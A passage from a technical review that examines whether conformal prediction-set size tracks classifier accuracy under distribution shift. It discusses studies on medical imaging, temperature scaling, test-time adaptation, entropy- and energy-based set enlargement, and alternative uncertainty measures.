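Both patterns appear in a study of pancreatic cancer. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to classify tumours as classical or basal-like, two subtypes that respond differently to chemotherapy. They calibrated the conformal thresholds on 21 tumours from one collection and applied them to 150 tumours from another. Every prediction set held one label or none, so the number of each kind can be calculated from the published percentages.

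| Method and coverage target | Empty | One label, right | One label, wrong | Mean set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, 95% | 0 | 128 | 22 | 1.00 | 85.3% |
| Split conformal, 95% | 1 | 127 | 22 | 0.99 | 84.7% |
| CV+, 95% | 7 | 117 | 26 | 0.95 | 78.0% |
| Weighted split conformal, 80% | 18 | 123 | 9 | 0.88 | 82.0% |
| CV+, 80% | 39 | 106 | 5 | 0.74 | 70.7% |

Conformal risk control used one threshold for both subtypes, while the other methods set one for each. CV+ reused its calibration tumours through cross-validation. At the 95% target, conformal risk control gave every patient exactly one label, and 22 of those labels were wrong. CV+ at the 80% target had the smallest sets and the lowest coverage, but only five wrong labels, because most of its misses were empty sets. A doctor could send the 39 patients with empty sets for further tests, but could not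 tell which 22 patients had a wrong label from conformal risk control.

In the study by Yasar and colleagues, the model ranked tumours almost as well in the new collection as in the old one, with an AUROC of 0.938 compared with 0.959. The study is therefore not an example of set size failing to reflect a large fall in accuracy. Yasar and colleagues also don't report set sizes for the original collection, so we can't tell whether the sets changed.

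The small calibration sample probably explains part of the missing coverage. Only nine of the 21 calibration tumours belonged to the rarer subtype. With nine examples and a 95% target, the finite-sample correction would put that label in every set, but Yasar and colleagues describe a plain quantile without the correction for their class-by-class method. When they calibrated on 70 tumours, coverage rose to 93.3% at the 95% target, but was 82.0% at the 90% target and 76.7% at the 80% target. They conclude that the shift between collections is the main cause of the missing coverage.

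They also recalibrated on 37 labelled tumours from the new collection. With a 95% target, coverage rose to 98.4%, and 61% of the sets were either empty or held both labels. An empty set always misses the true label, so at most 1.6% of the sets were empty, and the mean set size was about 1.6. The mean under the original thresholds was about 1.0, too low to show how often a second label was needed.

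### Small sets on the least reliable inputs

When a model makes confident errors, the inputs it gets wrong most often can have smaller prediction sets than moderately difficult inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* reports this for Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. The model was trained on images from one hospital, and a tenth of the test images came from another. The study estimated the model's reliability on each test image from its accuracy on the 50 most similar images in a separate labelled sample.

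On the least reliable images, where the model was right about 17% of the time, standard APS sets averaged 1.10 labels and covered only 20% of the true labels. On images of middling reliability, where it was right about half the time, the sets averaged 1.41 labels and covered 62%. A set with both labels always covers the truth, so at most 20% of the least reliable images can have had one. Given the average size of 1.10, at most 10% can have had an empty set, so at least 70% must have received a single wrong label.

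The same pattern appears, less severely, on CIFAR-10 when a tenth of the images have the strongest contrast corruption. Sets averaged 3.4 labels with 44% coverage on the least reliable images, 3.9 labels with 88% coverage on the middle group, and 1.5 labels on the most reliable images. Average set size therefore separates the most reliable images from the rest here, but ranks the other two groups in the wrong order.

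The study recalibrated its threshold on 500 labelled examples from the mixed test distribution instead of keeping a fixed threshold from the old data, but the worst group still had small, wrong sets.

The study's remedy is an audit model, which is trained on labelled examples to predict when the original model is likely to be wrong. With 2,000 labelled tissue images, one version raised coverage on the least reliable group to 90%, with sets averaging 1.32 labels, compared with 1.62 in the middle group. The task has only two labels, so when the audit model assigns a very high probability to the original answer being wrong, the set can contain just the other label. These repaired sets are also small, so their size still doesn't show where the original model fails.

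Kasa and colleagues report examples on whole datasets with a fixed threshold. ResNet-50's LAC sets averaged 3.4 labels on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but coverage was 0.50 on ImageNet-R and 0.03 on ImageNet-A. ViT-B's sets averaged 1.2 labels on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, with coverage of 0.80 and 0.47, respectively. They call this near-constant size undesirable. The ResNet-50 example also shows that this can happen when sets aren't singletons, since three or four labels can all be wrong without the set's size revealing it.

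### Why overconfident models have compact sets

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. This changes a model's confidence but not its accuracy. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. Practitioners usually choose T so that the model's confidence matches how often it is right, which means a temperature above 1 for the many networks that are overconfident.

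Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Confidence Calibration Help Conformal Prediction?* that this correction enlarges the sets. They reset the threshold each time they changed the temperature, so coverage stayed at about 90%. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mean APS size | Mean RAPS size |
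|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 77% | 8.8% → 4.1% | 4.91 → 7.25 | 4.16 → 6.29 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 78% | 10.9% → 3.6% | 4.01 → 6.78 | 3.32 → 5.66 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76% | 3.7% → 2.4% | 9.06 → 12.74 | 6.10 → 7.87 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 77% | 5.1% → 2.2% | 6.95 → 10.65 | 4.77 → 7.93 |

Overconfidence can also distort comparisons between models. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-101's APS sets are 18% smaller than ResNet-50's before the correction but only 6% smaller after it, so most of ResNet-101's apparent advantage came from being more overconfident.

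Lowering the temperature moves probability towards the top-ranked labels. Xi and colleagues prove that this never lowers any label's APS score and may raise it. If the threshold is then reset, it rises too, so the sets don't necessarily shrink, and their theorem about set size needs further assumptions. If the threshold stays fixed, higher scores can only push labels out, so APS sets can only shrink or stay the same.

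A shift that makes the model more confident can act like a lower temperature. For the scan with probabilities 0.52, 0.24, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.04, halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, giving about 0.77, 0.16, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.00. With the hospital's fixed thresholds, the LAC set shrinks from two labels to one and the APS set from four to three, while the RAPS set stays at three. If the top label is still right as often as before, accuracy stays the same while the average set size falls. If the shift also makes the model rank a wrong label first more often, average set size and accuracy both fall.

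In tests of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Xi and colleagues found that at very low temperatures, APS sets could become larger again and coverage became hard to maintain. A likely reason is that many scores then round to exactly 1, so the threshold can no longer separate the labels.

Xi and colleagues also propose choosing the temperature to make the sets small rather than to make the probabilities accurate. On ImageNet, this reduced the average APS set size from 10.9 labels to 3.91. They evaluated set size and coverage on unshifted data, where smaller sets at the same coverage are an improvement.

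Smaller sets may lose more coverage under shift. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, calibrated several scores for 90% coverage on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch. Coverage fell to 64% for APS, but to 38% for both LAC and RAPS, which produce smaller sets. A large APS set can still contain the true label when that label drops from first to tenth in the model's ranking, but a set of two or three labels can't. They compared different scores rather than different temperatures, so their result doesn't directly show that a lower temperature would reduce coverage under shift.

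### Adapting the model without labels

Some methods deliberately increase a model's confidence on shifted data. Test-time adaptation updates the network's weights while it is in use, with no labels. A common version minimises the entropy of the predictions,

h(x) = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x),

where p(y|x) is the probability of label y for input x and the sum runs over all the labels. Entropy is lowest when one label has all the probability, so minimising it makes the network more confident.

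Kasa and colleagues tested a version of test-time adaptation called ETA, which skips predictions similar to those it has already seen and gives more weight to confident ones. They kept the original conformal threshold. On ImageNet-R, adaptation raised ResNet-50's coverage from 0.50 to 0.62, while the average set shrank from 3.4 labels to 3.0. On the stream of changing ImageNet-C corruptions, coverage rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and the average set shrank from 3.1 labels to 2.9. Coverage was still far below the 0.90 target in both tests, and the average set size did not reflect the shortfall.

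Adaptation can also shrink the sets without improving them. With a simpler method called Tent, the average set on iWildCam's new cameras fell from 3.5 species to 2.6, while coverage fell from 0.83 to 0.81. A team that adapts its model this way can't compare the new mean set size with the old one, because the procedure directly changes the confidence that set size depends on.

### Enlarging sets when entropy is high

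Kasa and colleagues' own method, ECP, uses entropy to enlarge the sets. It calculates h(x) for every input in the new data and takes the value u that a share 1 − α of them do not exceed. With a 90% target, u is the 90th percentile. The set for input x then contains every label y for which

p(y|x) × max(1, u) ≥ τ.

This is LAC with the cut-off lowered from τ to τ/max(1, u). The maximum keeps the sets at least as large as ordinary LAC sets. A stronger version replaces u with u². The table shows the ResNet-50 results, with coverage in brackets.

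| Dataset | Fixed threshold | Scaled by u | Scaled by u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.5 (0.81) | 4.2 (0.86) | 7.6 (0.91) |
| ImageNet-R | 3.4 (0.50) | 9.1 (0.61) | 23.3 (0.72) |
| ImageNet-A | 3.4 (0.03) | 7.4 (0.10) | 15.1 (0.27) |

Set size now responds much more to the change of dataset, and sets are clearly larger on both harder datasets than on ImageNet-V2. But ImageNet-A has by far the lowest coverage, and its sets are still smaller than those on ImageNet-R. The same order holds for the other three networks tested. One of the paper's tables conflicts with this, listing 204 labels at 0.58 coverage on ImageNet-A for the same method. ImageNet-A has only 200 classes and that table's fixed-threshold figures also differ, so the two runs can't have been identical.

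Entropy scaling can also enlarge sets a lot when coverage is already close to the target. On the FMoW satellite images, fixed-threshold coverage was 0.87. The u² version raised coverage to 0.96 but increased the average set from 6.2 labels to 15.3. The size of the increase is therefore a poor guide to how much coverage was missing.

The method relies on the model's predicted probabilities showing that it is uncertain about the new data. Kasa and colleagues found that models tended to give the true label a lower probability on datasets with higher average entropy, which is why the scaling often helps. In the hospital example, though, the misclassified scan from the new machine has an entropy of only 0.17, compared with 1.09 for the scan from the old one. In a batch of scans like the new one, u would be 0.17, the multiplier would be 1, and every set would stay the same.

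Even a batch with maximum entropy wouldn't add diagnosis C to that scan's set, which would take a multiplier of 13. With five labels, entropy can't exceed log 5, or 1.61, so the multiplier is at most 1.61, or 2.59 when squared. With two labels, as in the pancreatic-cancer model, the maximum entropy is 0.69, so the multiplier is always 1 and entropy scaling can never change a set.

Combining the scaling with test-time adaptation gives a method called EACP. On ImageNet-R, its u² version reached 0.80 coverage with an average of 16.1 labels per set, compared with 0.72 and 23.3 for scaling alone. On the ImageNet-C stream, it reached 0.88 with 22.4 labels, compared with 0.84 and 36.6. Adaptation lowers the entropy and therefore the multiplier, so EACP can produce smaller sets with better coverage. Kasa and colleagues write that larger EACP sets consistently had lower coverage across the ImageNet-C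 corruptions. A monitoring team would want this relationship. But on ImageNet-A, EACP's coverage was only 0.30, and their tables give conflicting average set sizes of 10.1 and 19.1 labels. If the lower figure is correct, the sets were again smaller than on ImageNet-R.

Yilmaz and Heckel adjust the threshold differently, using the highest probability for each input. Suppose the target is 90% coverage, and this probability is below 0.40 for 10% of the new scans but only 3% of the calibration scans. Their method then recalibrates on the old labelled data for 97% coverage, which loosens the threshold. It also makes a second estimate from the most confident inputs and uses whichever estimate gives larger sets. For LAC, this almost closed the coverage gap on several shifted versions of ImageNet.

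Yilmaz and Heckel note that no method can guarantee coverage from unlabelled data. Their own method would worsen coverage when the model makes confident errors. If a shift raises the model's confidence throughout, both estimates give a stricter threshold and the sets shrink further, whereas ECP leaves them unchanged.

### Enlarging sets when energy is high

Softmax discards information that could reveal an unfamiliar input. Adding 10 to every logit, for example, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Akhavan Attar and colleagues recover this information with a quantity called the free energy,

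F(x) = −T log Σ exp(f(x, y)/T),

where f(x, y) is the logit of label y, T is a temperature and the sum runs over the labels. Adding 10 to every logit lowers F by 10. Familiar inputs tend to have large logits and therefore low energy.

A ResNet-56 gave its top label a probability of 1.0 on one CIFAR-100 image and 0.998 on another. The first prediction was correct, but the second image's true label ranked 27th. Almost any set based on these probabilities would be small and miss the true label for the second image. The negative energy, −F, separated the two images clearly, at 32.5 for the first and 14.1 for the second.

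Their method multiplies the ordinary nonconformity score S(x, y) by a factor G(x) that depends on the energy:

G(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(−βF(x))).

β controls the shape of this function, and G is close to −F when −F is large. Multiplying the scores by G is the same as keeping the old scores and giving each input its own threshold, q/G(x), where q is the threshold from calibration with the new scores. An unfamiliar input has a small G, so its threshold is looser.

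Akhavan Attar and colleagues took a ResNet-56 trained and calibrated on CIFAR-100 and tested it on scene photographs from Places365. They treat these images as coming from classes the network never saw, so coverage has no useful meaning and a small set is misleading. The table gives mean set sizes.

| Score and target | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | CIFAR-100, with energy | Places365, with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
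| APS, 90% | 3.17 | 6.18 | 3.16 | 86.76 |
| RAPS, 90% | 3.13 | 3.70 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| APS, 95% | 6.91 | 14.91 | 6.49 | 93.40 |
| RAPS, 95% | 8.17 | 8.95 | 6.18 | 9.05 |

Without energy, the average RAPS set size rises by only 18% at the 90% target and 10% at the 95% target from CIFAR-100 to Places365, even though the Places365 images show entirely different things. The APS average roughly doubles. With energy, APS sets include most of the 100 labels on average, but RAPS sets remain small. At the 95% target, energy hardly changes the RAPS average on Places365, so the contrast with CIFAR-100 becomes clearer mainly because the CIFAR-100 sets shrink.

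The scores can explain this difference. Suppose the familiar CIFAR-100 image above has an APS threshold of 0.95. The other image's G is 2.3 times smaller, so its threshold is about 2.19. APS scores can't exceed 1, so all 100 labels pass. RAPS adds a penalty that can push scores above 1, and with the hospital's settings only 13 labels would pass a threshold of 2.19. An APS average of 87 labels therefore probably means that most of the scenes received every label, not that 87 labels were plausible under the network's probabilities.

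The extra sensitivity comes from the energy, not from the conformal step. Calibration determines q from familiar data, and only G(x) loosens the threshold for an unfamiliar image. A team could see the same change by tracking average energy directly, without building any sets. The Places365 test doesn't show whether energy follows accuracy when the classes stay the same, as they would at the hospital. Akhavan Attar and colleagues prove that average energy rises with the rank of the true label, but their theorem concerns averages over the original data and assumes that training succeeded. An image with a misleading border could still produce large logits for the wrong diagnosis and therefore have low energy.

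## Is set size only a monotone transform of the nonconformity score?

With a fixed threshold, the model's probabilities determine every prediction set, so set size can't contain information about a new batch that the probabilities lack. Average set size is still not interchangeable with average confidence, where confidence is the probability of the model's top label. With two labels, set size usually ranks inputs in the same order as confidence, apart from ties, but a team could draw opposite conclusions from their averages over a batch. With more labels, even the rankings can differ.

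### The argument against set size

Suppose the hospital wants to estimate, for each new scan, the chance that the model's top diagnosis is right. An estimate based only on set size must be the same for every scan with a two-label set, while one based on the full list of probabilities can differ between scans where the second diagnosis barely reached the cut-off and scans where it nearly tied with the first. The best estimate from the full list is therefore at least as accurate as the best estimate from set size.

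Mehrtens and colleagues make a similar argument against studies that keep only one-label sets to raise accuracy, including the prostate study by Olsson and colleagues. One-label predictions are often more accurate than the rest, but Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's confidence. Conformal prediction controls neither the number of one-label sets nor their accuracy, so they think it adds nothing over picking the most confident predictions directly.

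For the version of APS in the hospital example, keeping the one-label sets selects the same scans as keeping those with at least 95% confidence, because a set holds one label if and only if the top probability reaches the cut-off of 0.95.

Mehrtens and colleagues illustrate the argument with HAM10K, a dataset of skin-lesion images in seven classes. They trained five networks with an average accuracy of 77.8% and calibrated APS on ten random samples of 500 images for each network. Overall coverage was close to its target but varied with set size. One-label sets, for which coverage is the same as accuracy, contained the true label more often than the target required.

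On the Camelyon17 tumour-detection images, coverage met its target at the three training clinics but missed it at two other clinics. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues studied the choice of individual predictions. They give no set sizes for the new clinics, so their experiments don't test whether mean set size follows accuracy.

They recommend selective classification instead, which uses labelled data to choose a confidence cut-off above which accuracy meets a target with high probability. It can need many labels. On Camelyon17, 1,000 labelled images were too few to guarantee any further gain in accuracy after rejecting 40% of predictions. The guarantee also assumes that new data resemble the calibration data, so the method doesn't solve the problem of distribution shift.

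There is also evidence that the response of set size to shift depends on the network. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to sort images of cervical cells into four categories, and built LAC, APS and RAPS sets with a 95% coverage target. When they added noise to the images, the sets grew for ResNet-50 but not for ResNet-18 or EfficientNet-B0. On bone marrow images, which were not in the training data, only EfficientNet-B0's sets grew. The researchers attribute these differences to the features each network extracts, not to the conformal methods.

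The argument covers split conformal prediction with a fixed threshold and a score based only on the probabilities, so it doesn't apply to the energy-based sets of Akhavan Attar and colleagues, which also use the logits. In the statistics blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica cautions against rejecting every conformal method because of the limits of the simplest one. Weighted conformal prediction, for example, also uses unlabelled inputs from the new hospital. Jessica also warns against describing the ordinary nonconformity score as a measure of how strange an input is, as if it could detect a shift.

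### Two labels: the same ranking but different averages

Take LAC with two labels and a cut-off τ of at most 0.5, and let p be the model's confidence. The top label has a probability of at least 0.5, so it always enters the set. The other label has probability 1 − p, so it enters if 1 − p is at least τ, which is the same as p being at most 1 − τ. Therefore

mean set size = 1 + share of inputs with confidence of at most 1 − τ.

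In the liver toxicity study, for example, counting the molecules at or below a confidence cut-off would have given the mean set size without building any sets. (Average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating accuracy, relies on a similar count but chooses its cut-off to match accuracy instead of coverage.)

APS gives the same formula with a different cut-off. For LAC with τ above 0.5, smaller sets indicate *less* confidence. In each case, set size depends only on whether the confidence is above or below a cut-off.

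But the number of inputs below a cut-off doesn't have to move with the average confidence. Suppose τ = 0.3, so a set holds both labels if the confidence is 0.70 or lower, and a shift changes the confidence on four inputs as follows.

| | Confidence | Average confidence | Set sizes | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.795 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| After | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |

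Average confidence falls, which suggests that accuracy has dropped, but the sets also get smaller, which by the usual advice suggests that it has not. Reversing the shift raises average confidence and makes the sets larger, so the two measures disagree in the opposite direction.

Whether set size or average confidence correctly indicates the change in accuracy depends on whether the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model is right as often as its confidence implies, expected accuracy falls from 79.5% to 75%, and set size is misleading. But if the model is overconfident on the first two inputs, with only an 80% chance of being right on each, and its other probabilities are accurate, expected accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, and average confidence is misleading.

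Mean set size and average confidence can disagree because the first depends on the distribution of confidence at a single point and the second on its whole range. Let F(t) be the share of inputs with a confidence of at most t. Mean set size is 1 + F(1 − τ), where 1 − τ is the cut-off, and average confidence is 1 minus the area under F between 0.5 and 1. If a shift raises F at every point in that range, average confidence falls and the sets grow. In the example, F falls between 0.60 and 0.75 and rises between 0.75 and 0.99. The cut-off is 0.70, so mean set size falls and is unaffected by the rise in F above 0.75.

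A team that plotted the whole distribution would see both changes. Set size still adds no information here, but replacing it with average confidence would change when the alarm goes off.

### What the labelled threshold contributes

One reason to prefer set size is that labelled data determine its threshold, whereas average confidence depends on a scale that may have little to do with how often the model is right. Temperature scaling shows the difference. With two labels, halving the temperature turns a probability p into p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²). A confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.69, 0.75 becomes 0.90, and 0.99 becomes almost 1.

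| Four-input example | Average confidence, before → after | Cut-off τ | Mean set size, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original temperature | 0.795 → 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.5 → 1.0 |
| Half the temperature | 0.85 → 0.90 | 0.155 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

Average confidence falls at one temperature and rises at the other, even though the inputs and the model's answers are identical. Mean set size is the same at both, provided the team calibrates the threshold after choosing the temperature and before deployment. Changing the temperature alters the calibration probabilities and the probabilities for new inputs in the same way, and it preserves their order. With more than two labels, changing the temperature can change the sets, as it did in the experiments by Xi and colleagues.

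Mean set size is therefore more stable here, but not necessarily correct. If the original probabilities were accurate, accuracy fell by 4.5 points and set size shrank at both temperatures when it should have grown. A team could also use the labelled data without conformal prediction, to choose a temperature that corrects the confidence or a cut-off for selective classification.

It can also help that set size doesn't depend on most of the distribution. Suppose two inputs rise in confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 while two others fall from 0.75 to 0.66. Average confidence stays at 0.825 because the gains cancel the losses, but with τ = 0.3, mean set size rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The extra confidence on the first two inputs doesn't change their set sizes. This is correct if the model was already right about them, because the extra confidence doesn't affect accuracy either.

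Set size is also easy to interpret and act on. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a rule that passes an input to a person if the input's prediction set is empty or exceeds a chosen size. A hospital could use the share of such sets to estimate how many scans its radiologists will need to review. The rule doesn't catch confident errors, because their sets are small.

Which labels a set contains can matter more than how many. Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven HAM10K conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment. At higher coverage targets, most sets contained conditions from both groups and so gave a doctor little help. A set of three benign conditions could be more useful than a set of one benign and one malignant condition, but it would count as more uncertain because it is larger.

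### With more labels, the rankings differ

With any number of labels, the mean LAC set size is

share of inputs whose top probability reaches τ + share whose second probability reaches τ + share whose third does, and so on.

The second and later terms depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other labels, which the confidence doesn't determine. The table applies the hospital's thresholds (0.20 for LAC and 0.95 for APS) to three scans.

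| Probabilities for diagnoses A to E | Confidence | Entropy | LAC size | APS size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.07, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.70, 0.26, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.55 | 1.30 | 1 | 5 |

The third scan has the lowest confidence and the highest entropy, yet its LAC set is smaller than the second scan's. The model spreads the remaining probability too thinly for any diagnosis other than A to reach 0.20. APS has the opposite mismatch, since the first scan has the highest confidence but its APS set contains every diagnosis.

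Set size isn't a monotone transform of confidence or of entropy in these examples. It is still a function of the five probabilities, so a team with them could reproduce any of the columns.

This also limits the claim that conformal sets add nothing over picking the most confident predictions. The claim holds for the one-label sets of APS, but LAC can give one label to the third scan and two to the second. Ranking by set size could therefore find the model's errors better or worse than ranking by confidence, and only experiments can show which.

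### Measures that use every threshold

Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*. They point out that with K labels, set size has at most K + 1 possible values, which leaves many inputs tied. They compare set size with measures based on each label's conformal p-value, which is the share of scores at least as bad as the label's own, counting the new input as one extra calibration example. The prediction set contains the labels whose p-values exceed α.

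In the hospital example, suppose the model gives diagnosis B a probability of 0.24. For two of the nine calibration scans, it gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.24 or less, so B's p-value is (2 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.3. Different scans can have the same prediction set but different p-values.

| Probabilities for diagnoses A to E | Conformal p-values | LAC set at 80% | Generalised Hartley measure |
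|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.24, 0.13, 0.07, 0.04 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | A, B | 0.49 |
| 0.70, 0.26, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | A, B | 0.43 |

The generalised Hartley measure averages the base-2 logarithm of set size over α from 0 to 1, counting an empty set as one label. For the first scan, the set has five labels when α is below 0.1, three from 0.1 to 0.2, two from 0.2 to 0.3, and at most one above 0.3. The average is 0.1 × (2.32 + 1.58 + 1) = 0.49. The second scan has a lower average because diagnosis C drops out of its set at a smaller α.

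Chau and colleagues tested how well each measure identifies a model's errors. They rejected the most uncertain inputs first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining inputs over rejection rates from 0% to 90%. The table gives this average in percent, using LAC.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Hartley | 87.31 | 97.82 | 85.14 | 88.07 |
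| Confidence | 87.28 | 96.73 | 85.30 | 86.88 |
| Entropy | 87.31 | 95.10 | 85.05 | 85.14 |
| Set size, 90% target | 86.08 | 91.38 | 84.29 | 87.06 |
| Set size, 99% target | 84.46 | 95.96 | 83.35 | 82.86 |

The Hartley measure beats set size on all four datasets. Set size at a 90% target does worse than confidence on three of them, by more than five points on Caltech-101. On ImageNet-V2, however, it does slightly better than confidence and about two points better than entropy. This shows that discarding detail can leave a ranking at least as useful as one from a standard measure based on the full probabilities. Calibration and test images both came from ImageNet-V2, though, so the result doesn't involve a shift between them.

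Some of the advantage over confidence comes from looking beyond the top label. The second-highest probability alone scores 97.68 on Caltech-101, almost as much as the Hartley measure, and needs no conformal step. Chau and colleagues show that one conformal measure, the second-largest p-value with LAC, can tie two inputs but never reverse their order by second-highest probability. This is the clearest case of a conformal measure that is only a monotone transform of something the model already provides. Its results differ from those of the second-highest probability by at most 0.01 points in this test.

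The performance of the finer measures also depends on the score. With APS, RAPS and a related score called SAPS, plain confidence beat all five tested p-value measures on all seven combinations of dataset and model. So the case against set size is stronger than the case for replacing it with another conformal measure.

#### When every set has one label

Chau and colleagues also tested whether the measures can distinguish shifted images from clean ones. They used a CIFAR-10 network with 94% accuracy and calibrated it on 5,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted versions of the same images, confidence had an AUROC of 68.6% and the Hartley measure 68.9%. Set size scored 65.3% with a 99% target, 51.6% with a 95% target and 50.0% with a 90% target, which is no better than guessing.

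At the 90% target, the cut-off was almost certainly above 0.5, so no set could hold two labels. Chau and colleagues also replaced empty sets with one-label sets in this comparison, so every set had one label and the mean size would be 1.0 on any data, however large the batch. Keeping the empty sets would preserve some information, but the least confident images would then have the smallest sets. The confidence values still partly separated clean from corrupted images, but the choice of threshold removed all of that information.

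The test was to detect whether an image had been corrupted, not whether the model had misclassified it, so it doesn't show how well any of these measures tracks accuracy.

Using every threshold doesn't help with fixed-width regression intervals either. Chau and colleagues prove that for common regression scores, including the absolute error in the airfoil example, the p-values cover the same range for every input. A measure that depends only on those values, and not on where they occur, is therefore the same for every input.

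#### Entropy as an average over cut-offs

Zhang and Bates give a theoretical reason not to treat set size as merely a poor substitute for entropy. When built from the true probabilities, the LAC set with cut-off λ is the best compromise between size and misses if a miss counts as much as 1/λ extra labels. Including a label with true probability p adds 1 to the penalty, and leaving it out adds p/λ on average, so including it is better when p is greater than λ.

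The lowest loss for the label is therefore the smaller of 1 and p/λ. Its average over λ between 0 and 1 is p + p log(1/p). Summing this over the labels gives 1 plus the entropy. Entropy thus combines the losses at every cut-off, while a prediction set depends on only one cut-off. Zhang and Bates prove the corresponding result for Shannon information, which measures how much an additional input feature reduces entropy.

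In one of their synthetic examples, two features provide nearly the same Shannon information, but one reduces set size more at coverage levels above 60% and the other reduces it more at lower levels. A team that uses sets at 90% coverage can therefore use set size to choose between the features, while Shannon information barely separates them. The theory assumes that the team calibrates a separate threshold for each choice of features. It therefore supports set size as a measure of usefulness at a given coverage, not of accuracy under a fixed threshold.

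### Set size and human disagreement

Set size might still be useful if it showed which inputs are inherently ambiguous, since a shift towards such inputs would lower accuracy. Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tested whether it does on four datasets in which several people had labelled each image. They trained eight networks and calculated the rank correlation of set size with the number of different labels people gave, and with the entropy of the network's probabilities. The table gives the range over the eight networks.

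| Dataset | Human labels, LAC | Human labels, APS | Entropy, LAC | Entropy, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (everyday objects) | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| MLRSNet (satellite images) | −0.01 to 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.06 | 0.25 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| FER+ (facial expressions) | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| ImageNet-ReaL (1,000 classes) | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.95 |

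Set size follows the network's own uncertainty much more closely than it follows human disagreement, which fits the view that it mostly repeats information already in the probabilities. But Hagos and Lundström don't report how well the entropy itself matches the human labels, so we can't tell how much of the weak match with human disagreement comes from the networks and how much from reducing their probabilities to a count.

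The lowest correlations with entropy suggest that set size loses detail. On CIFAR-10H, DenseNet121's LAC sets averaged 1.006 labels, and their size had a correlation of only 0.09 with entropy. ResNet34's sets averaged 1.062 labels, with a correlation of 0.39. When almost every set has one label, set size can't reflect differences in uncertainty among the inputs with one-label sets.

Human disagreement also differs from model error. People may give a satellite image the labels "airport" and "airplane" because both are correct, so their labels are little help in predicting whether a network will make a mistake. The weak correlations on MLRSNet are therefore poor evidence about accuracy.

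The cervical-cell study by Hagos and colleagues found better agreement between the size of each set and the number of different labels that four experts gave, with scores from 58% to 93% depending on the network and conformal method. But the sets contained exactly the same labels as the experts' answers only about a third of the time, so a set can have the right size but list the wrong diagnoses.

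In a study of radio galaxies, set size tracked human judgement slightly better than a finer measure did. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, sorted galaxies into three classes and calibrated the threshold on labels drawn at random from astronomers' votes. They compared set size with conformal confidence, the coverage level at which a set grows from one label to two. The correlation with the entropy of the astronomers' votes was 0.30 for set size and 0.26 for low conformal confidence. The order reversed for the entropy from a separate Bayesian network, where the correlations were 0.15 and 0.21. The test set had only about 157 galaxies, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

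Conformal confidence depends only on the score of the second label. Walls and colleagues note that it can therefore miss the difference between a galaxy whose top label is far ahead and one whose top label is only narrowly ahead.

Walls and colleagues also found that set size could be very sensitive to the coverage target. At 84% coverage, almost every set held one label. At 85%, many held two or three, and some jumped straight from one label to three. Many ambiguous galaxies had nearly identical scores, so a small change in the threshold moved them all across it. Walls and colleagues suspect that the astronomers contributed to this by choosing the same class whenever they were unsure.

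A fixed threshold can cause the same problem in monitoring. If many inputs have a label just below the threshold, a slight change in the probabilities could enlarge their sets even if the model's top labels and accuracy stayed the same. A team can check for this before deployment by recalculating mean set size on held-out data at slightly higher and lower coverage targets.

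## Can set size serve as an accuracy estimate or an alarm?

Mean set size is a poor estimate of accuracy, and other statistics computed from the same model outputs estimate it better. It is more useful as an alarm, but it can only show that the inputs have changed. A team still needs labels to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

### Estimating accuracy from prediction sets

Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, tried to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled images from its LAC sets. They reasoned that harder images get larger sets, but their estimate is not set size itself. For each image, they average the model's probabilities for the labels in its set, and then they average the results over all the images:

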